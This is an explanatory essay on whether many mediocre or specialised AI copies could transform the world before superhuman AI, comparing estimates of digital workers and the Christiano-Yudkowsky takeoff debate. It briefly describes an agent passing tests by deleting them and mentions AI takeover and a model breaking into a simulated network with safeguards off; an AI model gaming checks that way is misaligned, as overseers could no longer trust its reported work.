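# Could many AI systems weaker than human experts change the world before superhuman AI arrives?

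## What counts as weaker, numerous and superhuman

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on when a system will outperform the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Researchers disagree about whether AI has to reach that milestone before it transforms the world. Systems that fall short of human experts, or beat them in only a few fields, are cheap to run in very large numbers. Their combined work might therefore have enormous effects well before AI beats experts in nearly every field.

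The order of events matters for safety. If weaker AI transforms the world first, people have time to watch AI systems fail and misbehave while those systems are still weak enough to correct. They can also use AI labour to work on the harder problem of controlling AI smarter than humans. If the big effects come only with the smarter AI, people will face that problem with little practice and little AI labour to help.

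### Tokens, training and copies

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to turn an angry note to a landlord into a polite letter. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in small units called tokens. A token averages somewhat less than a word, so a 300-word letter is around 400 tokens. The model produces them one at a time, and each depends on all the text before it.

Training, the computation that makes a model, was the expensive part and happened months earlier. Thousands of chips processed trillions of tokens of text and adjusted the billions of numbers that make up the model until it became good at predicting what comes next. Writing the tenant's letter takes only inference, the computation that runs the finished model on a request. A much bigger job gives an idea of the price. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports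 that when the UK government's AI Security Institute set OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a simulated company network, the median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, the letter would cost a tenth of a cent.

While the tenant waits, thousands of other people are sending requests to the same model, and the developer's data centre runs a separate instance, or copy, for each of them. A trained model is a file of numbers that a computer can duplicate like a photograph, so an extra copy needs no training of its own, only the computing power to run it. By contrast, the second lawyer in a firm needed about as many years of schooling as the first.

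In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the pseudonymous writer devrandom estimates that the cluster Meta used to train Llama 3 70B could run about 1.2 million copies of the model at once. The cluster had about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip can produce about 2,000 tokens per second by serving many requests side by side, which is enough for 50 copies writing 40 tokens per second each. To apply this estimate to far more capable models, devrandom has to assume that the ratio of training compute to inference compute will stay roughly the same, which a new way of building AI could change.

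Copies of one model also learn differently from a crowd of people. If the developer trains the model a little further on a new skill, every copy can have that skill within hours. But readers who replied to devrandom pointed out that more than a million identical copies share the same blind spots, whereas a human workforce gains something from its variety.

Digital workers are a more useful unit than copies. One digital worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much as one full-time human, counting only tasks the AI can do. If a model needs ten copies and ten attempts to get one usable answer in the time a person would take, those ten copies make one digital worker. A copy that works faster than a human can count as more than one. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that when AI fully automates AI research, there will be 20,000 copies, each running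 at 50 times human speed, which multiplies out to a million human researchers. Each of those copies is roughly as good as the tenth-best human in the field, so the guess describes a late stage, when AI is no longer weaker than human experts. The same multiplication applies to weaker models, but with a discount for quality that nobody knows how to set in general.

### Mediocre, specialised and broadly superhuman AI

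AI can be weaker than human experts in two ways. Mediocre AI can attempt a wide range of expert tasks, such as drafting a contract, making a diagnosis or writing a computer program, but it does them worse than a human expert and makes mistakes that a professional would catch. Specialised AI matches or beats experts in some fields and falls well short in others. A chess engine is the extreme case. Broadly superhuman AI is better than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The early phase is the period when people widely use mediocre or specialised AI and broadly superhuman AI does not yet exist.

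Mediocre and specialised AI would change the world in different ways. Mediocre AI matters only if quantity can make up for quality, through many attempts, long chains of small steps and lots of checking. Specialised AI is good enough in its own field, but it lacks other skills, and most jobs need several. Any part of a job that doesn't speed up (a bottleneck) limits how fast the whole job can go. For example, a company whose AI writes software overnight still has to wait for someone to decide what to build.

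AI acquires skills unevenly, so the early phase has no single starting date. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), an essay from the ACS research group, divides the history of each field into stages. First, people clearly outperform machines. Next, in the "cyborg" stage, teams of humans and AIs outperform either alone. In some fields, a third stage follows in which AI does so well that human help adds nothing. A comment under the essay proposes identifying the stage by asking whether the best way to spend $1,000 on a project is all on people, all on AI, or on a mix of the two. By that test, chess reached the AI-only stage long ago, though some readers objected that strong players with engines may still add a little in correspondence games. In 2023, the essay placed programming in the cyborg stage and alignment research in the human stage.

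*Cyborg Periods* also gives a reason to care about the mixed stage even if it is short. Human-AI teams can do more than people could before, and people can still influence the outcome. Once AI is clearly stronger, it may be too late to change course. *Cyborg Periods* concedes that the extra power can be put to bad uses as easily as good ones.

### Three ways of being smarter

*Superintelligence 5* (2014), part of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any one of them. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things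 that other animals can't. The reading group compares these to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

Speed and numbers help in different ways. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet in a hurry. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching at once finish only a bit sooner than one would alone. Numbers help most when people can divide a task and work on the pieces side by side, but they still have to spend time communicating to fit the pieces together.

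In Bostrom's terms, the dispute about weaker AI is over whether speed and numbers will transform the world before quality does. But weaker AI can matter without being superintelligent in any of these three senses. By his definition, a collective superintelligence must outperform every existing mind or organisation by a wide margin "across many very general domains", in the wording of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*. A million copies that together write software faster than any company, but do little else well, wouldn't meet that definition and could still upend an industry.

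Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, since fast or numerous systems could work on designing better ones. An early phase that relied on speed and numbers could therefore end because its own systems had designed more capable successors.

### Alignment, and what would count as changing the world

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Suppose a programmer asks an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, to make a program pass its tests. The programmer wants the agent to repair the program, but the agent could satisfy the literal request by deleting the tests. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes the goal modestly, as "robust reasonable compliance" rather than getting an AI to love humanity. Even this is difficult, because the AI has to comply in situations the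 developer never tried.

Checking an AI's work gets harder as the AI becomes more capable than the people checking it. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no trusted adult to turn to, and must hire a grown-up to run it. The child can interview candidates but has no good way to tell an honest, competent one from a charming fraud. People using weaker AI are more like ordinary employers, because they usually understand the work. That is why it matters for alignment whether weaker AI changes the world before superhuman AI arrives.

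"Changing the world" can also mean several things. One is economic growth, with AI doing so much useful work that output rises far faster than it has in living memory. Another is faster research, measured by how many years' worth of discoveries are made in one year. A third is a shift in the balance between attackers and defenders, most obviously in computer security, where cheaper break-ins would change what every company must guard against. One of these changes could happen without the others. Cheaper hacking could do great damage in a year of ordinary economic growth, and a burst of discoveries in mathematics might take decades to affect anyone's wages.

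In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If he was right, a large amount of additional thinking should speed up nearly everything, even if each piece of it is unremarkable. The effect would be smaller if other things limit progress, such as laboratory experiments that take months or the time a government needs to approve a drug.

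### Where AI stands in December 2026

The label "specialised" fits the AI of late 2026 better than the other two, though the models are far broader than a chess engine. AI is ahead of the experts in parts of mathematics. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He produced the proof with the company's model Claude. The same kind of model may still struggle to plan a wedding, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

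Some security work looks similar. The AI Security Institute spent five months building the simulated network that GPT-6.2 Astra attacked, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 attempts, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The designers had not planted a way in, so the model had to find its own. But the conditions favoured the model. The institute had switched off its safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave it a better starting position than intended. The institute also warned that few real organisations run a network like this one, according to Help Net Security. The result is strong evidence that the model is skilled at breaking into systems, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a particular company with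 a good security team.

AI is still mostly an assistant in AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal work. It concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to an Anthropic co-founder quoted by ETV Bharat in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI does worse on open-ended projects than on well-defined ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work on both and rejected it.

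Current AI is weaker than human experts at some tasks but not at others, and this is sometimes true of a single model. A claim about what weaker AI can or can't do therefore means little unless it specifies the task.

### The competing answers

Opinion is split three ways on whether weaker AI will change the world first. Some researchers expect many weaker AIs to come first, because training a capable model takes so much computing power that anyone who can do it can then run huge numbers of copies. They expect this to happen well before any single copy outperforms an expert across the board.

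Others think a single jump in ability will matter more than any amount of work by weaker AIs. *The Problem* agrees that weak AIs will show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills", but doubts that AI will stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. It argues that evolution could not easily enlarge the human brain, because a wider birth canal would have made walking harder, whereas an AI developer can often just connect more chips. On this view, the early phase is real but too short to have the largest effect.

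A third camp expects slow change whichever kind of AI arrives. Firms have to reorganise and satisfy regulators, and people have to learn to trust the results. More or smarter AI can speed this up only to a limited extent.

People also disagree about whether an early phase, if it happens, would help with alignment. Some think it would, because people can supervise weaker systems more easily and can use them for alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives this as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, but warns that the company "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Others think the phase would not help, or not enough. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* states that an "AI scientist" will not solve the safety problem. Agents that could work on alignment can also work on building stronger AI, which might leave alignment researchers with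 less time than they had before.

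## The case that many mediocre or specialised AIs come first

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the case for weaker AIs coming first in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). He expects mediocre or specialised AI to change the world through the sheer quantity of its thinking before broadly superhuman AI does.

The forecast starts with a short calculation of how many copies of a model can run on the hardware that trained it. The more debatable step is inferring from that number how good each copy has to be.

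### From training costs to copies

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with p parameters needs about 2p operations per token. Finnveden writes this as kp, so that k can also account for inefficiencies such as chips waiting for data.

To train a model, the computer runs it forwards, as in ordinary use, and then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the forward step, so training takes about 3kp operations per token.

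The remaining question is how many tokens the model trains on. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found with a model called Chinchilla that developers get the most out of a fixed budget by increasing the training text in step with the number of parameters. Their ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. If m stands for this ratio, the model trains on mp tokens, and the whole of training costs

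3kp × mp = 3kmp² operations.

Training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to run but a hundred times as much to train.

Suppose the developer's hardware finishes this job in N seconds. It must be performing 3kmp²/N operations per second. When training is over, the developer can use the same hardware to run the model, at kp operations per token, and the output is

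(3kmp²/N) ÷ kp = 3mp/N tokens per second.

The result holds because training takes three times as much compute per token as running the model. Hardware that processed mp tokens in N seconds of training can therefore process 3mp tokens in the next N seconds by running the model.

Suppose a model with a billion parameters trains on 20 billion tokens in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The same hardware can then run the model at 60,000 tokens per second. Training a model with ten billion parameters in the same 12 days takes a hundred times as much hardware. Each token from the larger model takes ten times as much computation, so the larger cluster can produce 600,000 tokens per second, enough to run ten times as many copies.

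This argument only works if developers respond to bigger training jobs by adding hardware. They could instead run the original cluster for a hundred times as long, but that would take more than three years. Finnveden cites an analysis that puts the practical limit on a training run at 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake anyone who took longer. The argument also depends on being able to split training across many chips working in parallel, which has been possible so far.

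The number of copies rises further if a model has to learn from long tasks. A model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, but one learning to run an hour-long experiment may get feedback only at the end, so each lesson takes as much computation as processing many tokens. Finnveden therefore multiplies the computation needed for training by a factor H. Running the model takes the same computation as before, so the number of copies also rises by a factor of H. For a model with 100 trillion parameters and a year of training on ordinary text, he estimates 200 million tokens per second. If each lesson lasts an hour and training takes three months, the estimate rises to about a trillion tokens per second.

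### A quarter of the world's chips

For his main example, Finnveden used an estimate that the world's graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's AI chips (TPUs) could together perform about 4×10²¹ operations per second in 2023. He assumed that people would want to devote at least a quarter of this, 10²¹, to AI of roughly human level if they had it. He then worked out what model a developer could train with that much hardware in a year, and how much output the model could produce when run on the same hardware.

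A year is about 3×10⁷ seconds, so the training budget is 3×10²⁸ operations. Finnveden sets k at 4, doubling the usual two operations per parameter because chips in practice run at about half their rated speed, and keeps m at 20. Training then takes 3 × 4 × 20 × p², or 240p², operations. Setting this equal to the budget gives a p of about 1.1×10¹³, or 11 trillion parameters. The model would train on about 220 trillion tokens, roughly 15 times the 15 trillion that *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives for Llama 3.

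Each token from this model costs 4 × 1.1×10¹³ operations. Dividing 10²¹ by that number gives about 23 million tokens per second. (One line of the published calculation has 1.6×10¹³ parameters where it should have 1.1×10¹³. With the larger number the answer would be about 16 million, so this is a slip in the writing and doesn't affect the result.)

Finnveden treats 23 million as a rough lower bound for any model the world has enough chips to train. If human-level AI needs a smaller model, each token will take less compute, so the same quarter of the world's chips will produce more tokens. If it needs a larger model, nobody can train it until the world has more chips. He admits that a quarter is probably too high, since many GPUs have too little memory to run a model this big. But some chips unsuited to training could still run the finished model.

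The bound also depends on models continuing to need a lot of training text. If a model of the same size could learn as much from a hundredth of the data, training it would take a hundredth of the computation, and the cluster that trained it could run only a hundredth as many copies.

Twenty-three million tokens per second could come from a few very fast copies or from many slow ones. Speed matters because some work has to happen in sequence. Finnveden was unsure how fast future models would run, but he expected bigger models to lower the speed and better chips and methods to raise it. The best published figure for a large model in 2023 was about 34 tokens per second, and GPT-4 usually ran at 20 or fewer. At 50 tokens per second, his 23 million would make roughly 500,000 streams of text, each faster than a person can read. The assumption of 50 has held up well. Spot checks in Epoch AI's *Is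 a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found three leading models running at 30 to 60 tokens per second in spring 2026.

Copies of a model can also share their work faster than people can. A model writes one token at a time, but it can take in a long text all at once. Ten copies could pursue ten lines of thought, and each could then read what the other nine had written almost immediately.

### What one token would be worth

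Finnveden points out that 23 million tokens per second is far more than the number of human AI researchers working at any moment. If each token contributed as much as one second of a researcher's thought, AI would be doing the work of 23 million researchers, and the human contribution would be tiny. AI's total contribution to research must therefore have overtaken that of humans earlier, when each token contributed much less.

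*How large of an army could you make with the first 'human-level' AGIs?*, another attempt at counting copies, assumes that there are 200,000 AI researchers and engineers worldwide. If that is right, and all 23 million tokens go to AI research, AI catches up with the humans when the average token does as much work as a researcher does in just under a hundredth of a second. If only a tenth of the tokens do, the threshold rises to just under a tenth of a second.

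A person who thinks at 380 words per minute gets through about eight tokens per second, so each token takes about an eighth of a second. On the same assumptions, AI would match human researchers when its tokens were worth about a fourteenth as much as theirs. That is still a large gap in quality, but much smaller than comparing a hundredth of a second with a full second suggests.

Finnveden expects AI systems to make up for weak individual thoughts by thinking for much longer than a skilled human would need, splitting work into small pieces for other copies, and generating huge numbers of solutions and evaluating them all before picking one. A user might see only the final answer and mistake the system for one very clever AI. He thinks this approach would also make AI easier to align for a given amount of useful output.

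This step assumes that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence, as Finnveden notes in a footnote. If they can't, he writes, humans might dominate AI research until AIs "get it", and then AIs would take over by a huge margin. The arithmetic about copies would still be correct, but none of the hundreds of thousands of streams of text would contain the idea needed to solve the problem.

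### Seven million digital workers

Finnveden's example was hypothetical, but people can now do the calculation for real models and chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy on tasks that its model GPT-5 could do. It needed to know how many tokens GPT-5 produced in a day and how many tokens made up a human's working day. It estimated each number in two ways.

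Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token count in two ways, from its hardware and from ChatGPT's usage. It estimated that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 takes between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so that hardware could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, which comes to about 20 trillion tokens at 4,000 tokens per message, with some extra for outside developers. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and settled on 19 trillion.

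Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens a person produces in a working day from the speed of thought. At 380 words per minute, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million digital workers. This treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, which may be far too generous.

Epoch AI also looked at how many tokens GPT-5 needs to complete a task, using data from METR's software tests, which record how long people take on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

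Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, and all the leading AI companies together employ perhaps 10,000 people, many of whom aren't researchers. But the world's workforce is several hundred times larger than 7 million, so Epoch AI doubts that this many digital workers could cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do every job.

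The METR figures also imply how much of a programmer's time each token replaces. If GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour's work, each token replaces between 1/280 and 1/28 of a second. Finnveden's argument puts the crossover at a little under a hundredth of a second, which is within this range. His picture of plentiful but individually weak tokens fits GPT-5 quite well on tasks of this kind. But in late 2025, GPT-5 could not do the rest of a researcher's job, however many tokens it used.

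Epoch AI estimates that a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour spent fixing some code, while GPT-5, at $10 per million tokens, does the same task for $1 to $10. This comparison leaves out the cost of checking. If an engineer on $80 an hour needs 15 minutes to check the fix, that costs $20, more than the AI does, and the saving shrinks from over 90% to about 70%. If software can do the checking, nearly all of the saving remains.

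Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers assumed that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for all purposes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the total at 1.74 million by December 2025, which would raise the estimate to about 11 million workers if the other assumptions still held. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecast a further increase of roughly fourfold during 2026. If that happened, and if newer models use no more computation per task than GPT-5 did, OpenAI could now deploy more than 40 million digital workers. Newer models may well use more, though, since developers often get better results by increasing computation.

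### Twenty thousand experts

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, arrived at a far smaller number in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He considered models such as OpenAI's o3, which do better on hard problems when they use more computation on each one. If developers can improve AI's abilities this way, the first AI to match top human experts might be so expensive to run that there would be few copies of it.

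Greenblatt begins with how many expert-level AIs OpenAI could afford to run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing in a year, or $570,000 an hour. If its spending triples every year, it will spend about $15 million an hour after three years. A top human expert costs about $300 an hour, and Greenblatt supposes that the first AI of the same ability costs ten times as much. The budget would then pay for 5,000 of these AIs at once. Because they run around the clock, they work about four times as many hours as a person and are equivalent to 20,000 human experts. Earlier estimates, including Finnveden's, implied tens or hundreds of millions.

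Epoch AI's figure is 350 times larger than Greenblatt's, mostly because the two use very different prices for an hour of work. With Greenblatt's $15 million an hour and Epoch AI's $1 to $10 for an hour's worth of work, the same calculation gives between 6 million and 60 million human equivalents. The prices differ because Epoch AI was counting a model that existed in 2025, on tasks it could already do, while Greenblatt was counting future systems that would outperform the best experts, at the moment when such systems first became possible.

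Other estimates disagree because they define a worker differently. A common method is to divide the available computing power by that of a human brain. When Epoch AI did this, assuming 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain, it found that the same OpenAI hardware was equivalent to only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of its main estimate. *How large of an army could you make* instead assumes that AI would need 10¹⁷ operations to do one second's worth of human thinking, and mentions that the writer Holden Karnofsky uses 10¹⁴. Using his number instead makes the count a thousand times larger for the same hardware.

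| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's GPUs and TPUs in 2023 | 50 tokens per second from a model with 11 trillion parameters | About 500,000 streams |
| Epoch AI, speed of thought | OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 240,000 tokens a day | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, METR tasks | The same | 0.8 to 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 to 24 million |
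| Epoch AI, human brain | The same | 10¹⁵ operations per second | About 100,000 |
| *How large of an army could you make* | The chips from one training run in 2050 | 10¹⁷ operations per second of human thought | About 1 million copies, each at 100 times human speed |
| Greenblatt | Three years of growth in OpenAI's budget | $3,000 an hour | 20,000 |

Greenblatt doesn't expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4, roughly as capable, and finished training about a year and a half later, which is a 20-fold improvement per year. He picked this example because it is striking, but he expects AI research to be moving faster by the time AI matches top experts. If efficiency improved 50-fold in a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million. He told a reader that the scarcity might last three months or less.

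He thinks even a short period of scarcity would matter. By the time expert-level AI was abundant, its developers could spend the same money on fewer, much more capable systems. Broadly superhuman AI would then arrive together with the many expert-level AIs, rather than long after them.

High running costs are a problem for anyone who expects millions of expert-level AIs from the first day, but less so for Finnveden, whose argument is about what happens before AI reaches that level. If the first expert-level AI costs $3,000 an hour, millions of copies of weaker models will still be running alongside it for a few dollars an hour each. Greenblatt adds that a developer might prefer the weaker models, because when extra computation can go to either harder tasks or more tasks, running many cheaper systems may be a better use of the chips than running a few top ones.

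### Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens

Companies now publish some of their actual token counts. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the edited text of a speech by Google's chief executive that May, put the company's total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The May 2026 total is equivalent to 1.2 billion tokens per second, over 50 times as many as in Finnveden's example. Traffic from developers using Google's models in their own products then rose from 19 billion tokens a minute to 32 billion by October, according to ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026).

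Most of Google's tokens are probably text that the models read, so the total doesn't show that Google is already running 50 times Finnveden's half a million streams. A search summary, for instance, involves reading several web pages to write one paragraph. Epoch AI assumes that models read eight tokens for every one they write, which leaves about 130 million written tokens per second.

Google's models are also far smaller than the one in the example. Google doesn't publish their sizes, so Epoch AI used a Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, as a stand-in for a large modern system. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Finnveden's model would use 11 trillion, about 340 times as many. Even if every Google model were as large as Kimi K2.6, the computing power Google uses to read and write 1.2 billion tokens per second would run Finnveden's model at only about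 3.5 million tokens per second, around a seventh of his 23 million. The true fraction is probably lower, since many search summaries surely come from smaller models.

Epoch AI also calculated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The result depends heavily on how much text each request contains. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens per second. With 25,000 tokens of input, which is typical of an agent that writes software, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000, only 500 million.

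Finnveden's formula doesn't account for this drop because it assumes that every token takes the same computing resources to produce. To write each token, a model uses stored data about all the text so far. The chips must fetch this data from memory each time, along with the model's parameters. One fetch of the parameters can serve hundreds of users, but each user's stored data must be fetched separately. The longer the text, the more time the chips spend fetching this data and comparing each new token with it.

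The Blackwell chips make up two-fifths of the world's computing power. At 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI considers acceptable, they could support about 570 million streams with short requests or about 14 million with the longest ones. Agents that do a human's job over many hours have to process long texts, so the lower number is the better guide to how many digital workers the chips could run.

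Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, counting both input and output. Even with a model as large as Kimi K2.6, the Blackwell chips could handle all of that with capacity left over, as long as requests are short or of medium length. That spare capacity may not last. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a given size grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. If that continues, anyone who wants to run ten million agents on one problem will have to outbid many other users.

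Some workplaces already resemble Finnveden's picture. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million written tokens per employee per day. That is equivalent to about four digital workers per employee by the speed-of-thought measure, or between an eighth of a worker and slightly more than one by the measure based on METR's tasks.

### What has changed since 2023

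The world has many more AI chips than it did in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year before. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running. An H100 can perform around 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the installed chips could perform about 1.6×10²², four times Finnveden's figure for 2023. The true growth is greater, because his figure included GPUs that are no use for large models.

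Four times as much hardware only doubles his lower bound, because the developer would use the extra computation for a model with twice as many parameters, and each token would require twice as much computation. With a quarter of the new total, his formula gives a model with 22 trillion parameters and about 45 million tokens per second, or 900,000 streams.

Developers have chosen to train smaller models than this on much more text than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, because smaller models cost less to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or over 200 per parameter, ten times the ratio in Finnveden's example. With a fixed training budget, using ten times as much text per parameter means training a model about a third of the size, so the same hardware can run about three times as many copies. His 23 million tokens per second would become about 70 million. Each copy would be slightly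 less capable, since the Chinchilla ratio produces the most capable model for a given training budget.

Many models now contain a large number of smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Kimi K2.6 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token, which cuts the operations per token by a factor of 30. This also raises the number of copies that can run, but by a factor of less than 30, because the chips still have to hold all trillion parameters in memory. With hundreds of users at once, they also have to fetch nearly all of them.

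These savings explain how one company's chips could produce 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million per second, when Finnveden calculated only 23 million per second for a quarter of the world's hardware. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters per token, at least 37 times fewer than his hypothetical model.

Reasoning models reduce the number of AI workers because they write long chains of intermediate thoughts before they answer, which takes many more tokens per task. At Epoch AI's rate for human thought, a person gets through 30,000 tokens in an hour. GPT-5 uses between 3 and 33 times as many for an hour's worth of software work. A commenter on Finnveden's essay cited an even more extreme case, in which a leading system on SWE-bench (a test in which AI repairs faults in real software) used a median of 2.6 million tokens per repair. At the same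 rate of human thought, that is about 11 working days.

Reasoning models also have features of both many weak thinkers and one strong one. A model that writes a million tokens to solve a problem is doing what Finnveden predicted, "churning through many more explicit thoughts" than a skilled human would need. Yet it can reach an answer that no number of quick attempts would have reached, and Greenblatt's expensive experts come from the same technique. Reasoning models can therefore be cited in support of both forecasts, and which forecast fits them better depends on how steeply the price rises with task difficulty.

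Finally, a developer's largest training run now uses only a modest part of its computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its chips about equally between research and running models for customers in 2025. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. Finnveden's formula counts only the hardware that trained the model, so a developer that used all its chips to run the model could run several times as many copies as the formula gives.

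Whether a company would want to use all its chips to run copies of an AI depends on what the copies are for. If they write software for customers, the company can give them every chip it has. If they do AI research, their experiments need chips too, so a lab that used its entire fleet to run a million AI researchers would have no chips left to test their ideas.

### One task at a time

Finnveden ends with a caveat that could undermine his claim about mediocre AIs. There may never be a stage in which many AIs that perform poorly on their own can together match a human. AI may instead take over one task at a time, as it becomes good enough at each, and the uses in which it is worse than people may never matter much.

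A law firm might have an AI that finds unusual clauses in contracts better than any junior lawyer but gives poor advice on whether to sue. The firm would use the AI to check every contract, but it would have no use for 10,000 pieces of poor advice unless it could quickly spot the good one among them. On this view, specialised AI matters most in the early phase, and a forecaster needs to know which tasks AI will be able to do first more than how many copies will be running. Finnveden thought this would also change what early AI could do for alignment. He said he would welcome an analysis of which tasks would come first, but did not attempt one.

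The caveat affects how to read every count of digital workers. Epoch AI's 7 million were workers only on the tasks GPT-5 could do, and a firm can't assign them other work. A reader put a similar objection to Greenblatt, saying that counting AIs as human equivalents makes most sense when an AI has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a person, and misleads when it is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Greenblatt replied that the count still works as a minimum for AI that beats people at everything, because such an AI can replace a person anywhere. He agreed that it doesn't necessarily make sense for earlier AIs, but added that they might be the key to understanding the risk, since they could greatly speed up AI research without speeding up much else.

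## The case that one jump in ability will matter more than numbers

Finnveden allowed that AIs might contribute little to research until they "get it", and then overtake people by a huge margin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long expected something like this. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued for the opposite view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). The two disagree mainly about how much the world will have changed before "takeoff", the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In September 2021 they argued about this in an online chat, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay.

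### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it first. He also argues that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as big an effect. If both claims are true, weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time anyone builds broadly superhuman AI.

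Christiano thinks investors will make sure that AI transforms the world before it can take over. Suppose a company can raise some sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, a rival could have raised half as much, trained a less capable AI that still transformed the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. In programming, he expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up the work long before AI became dangerous.

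He also proposed a testable prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would pass the test, because output would also double over the four years containing it. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

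Christiano calls a takeoff that passes this test "slow", but *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that it would still be much faster than any mainstream forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Impressive systems that change little

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first. He objects that statements like Christiano's are often "true, but not the way the person visualized them". The first nuclear reactor and the Wright Flyer both had slightly worse predecessors that had nothing like the same effect. An hour before the reactor sustained a chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, there was a pile of uranium and graphite that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

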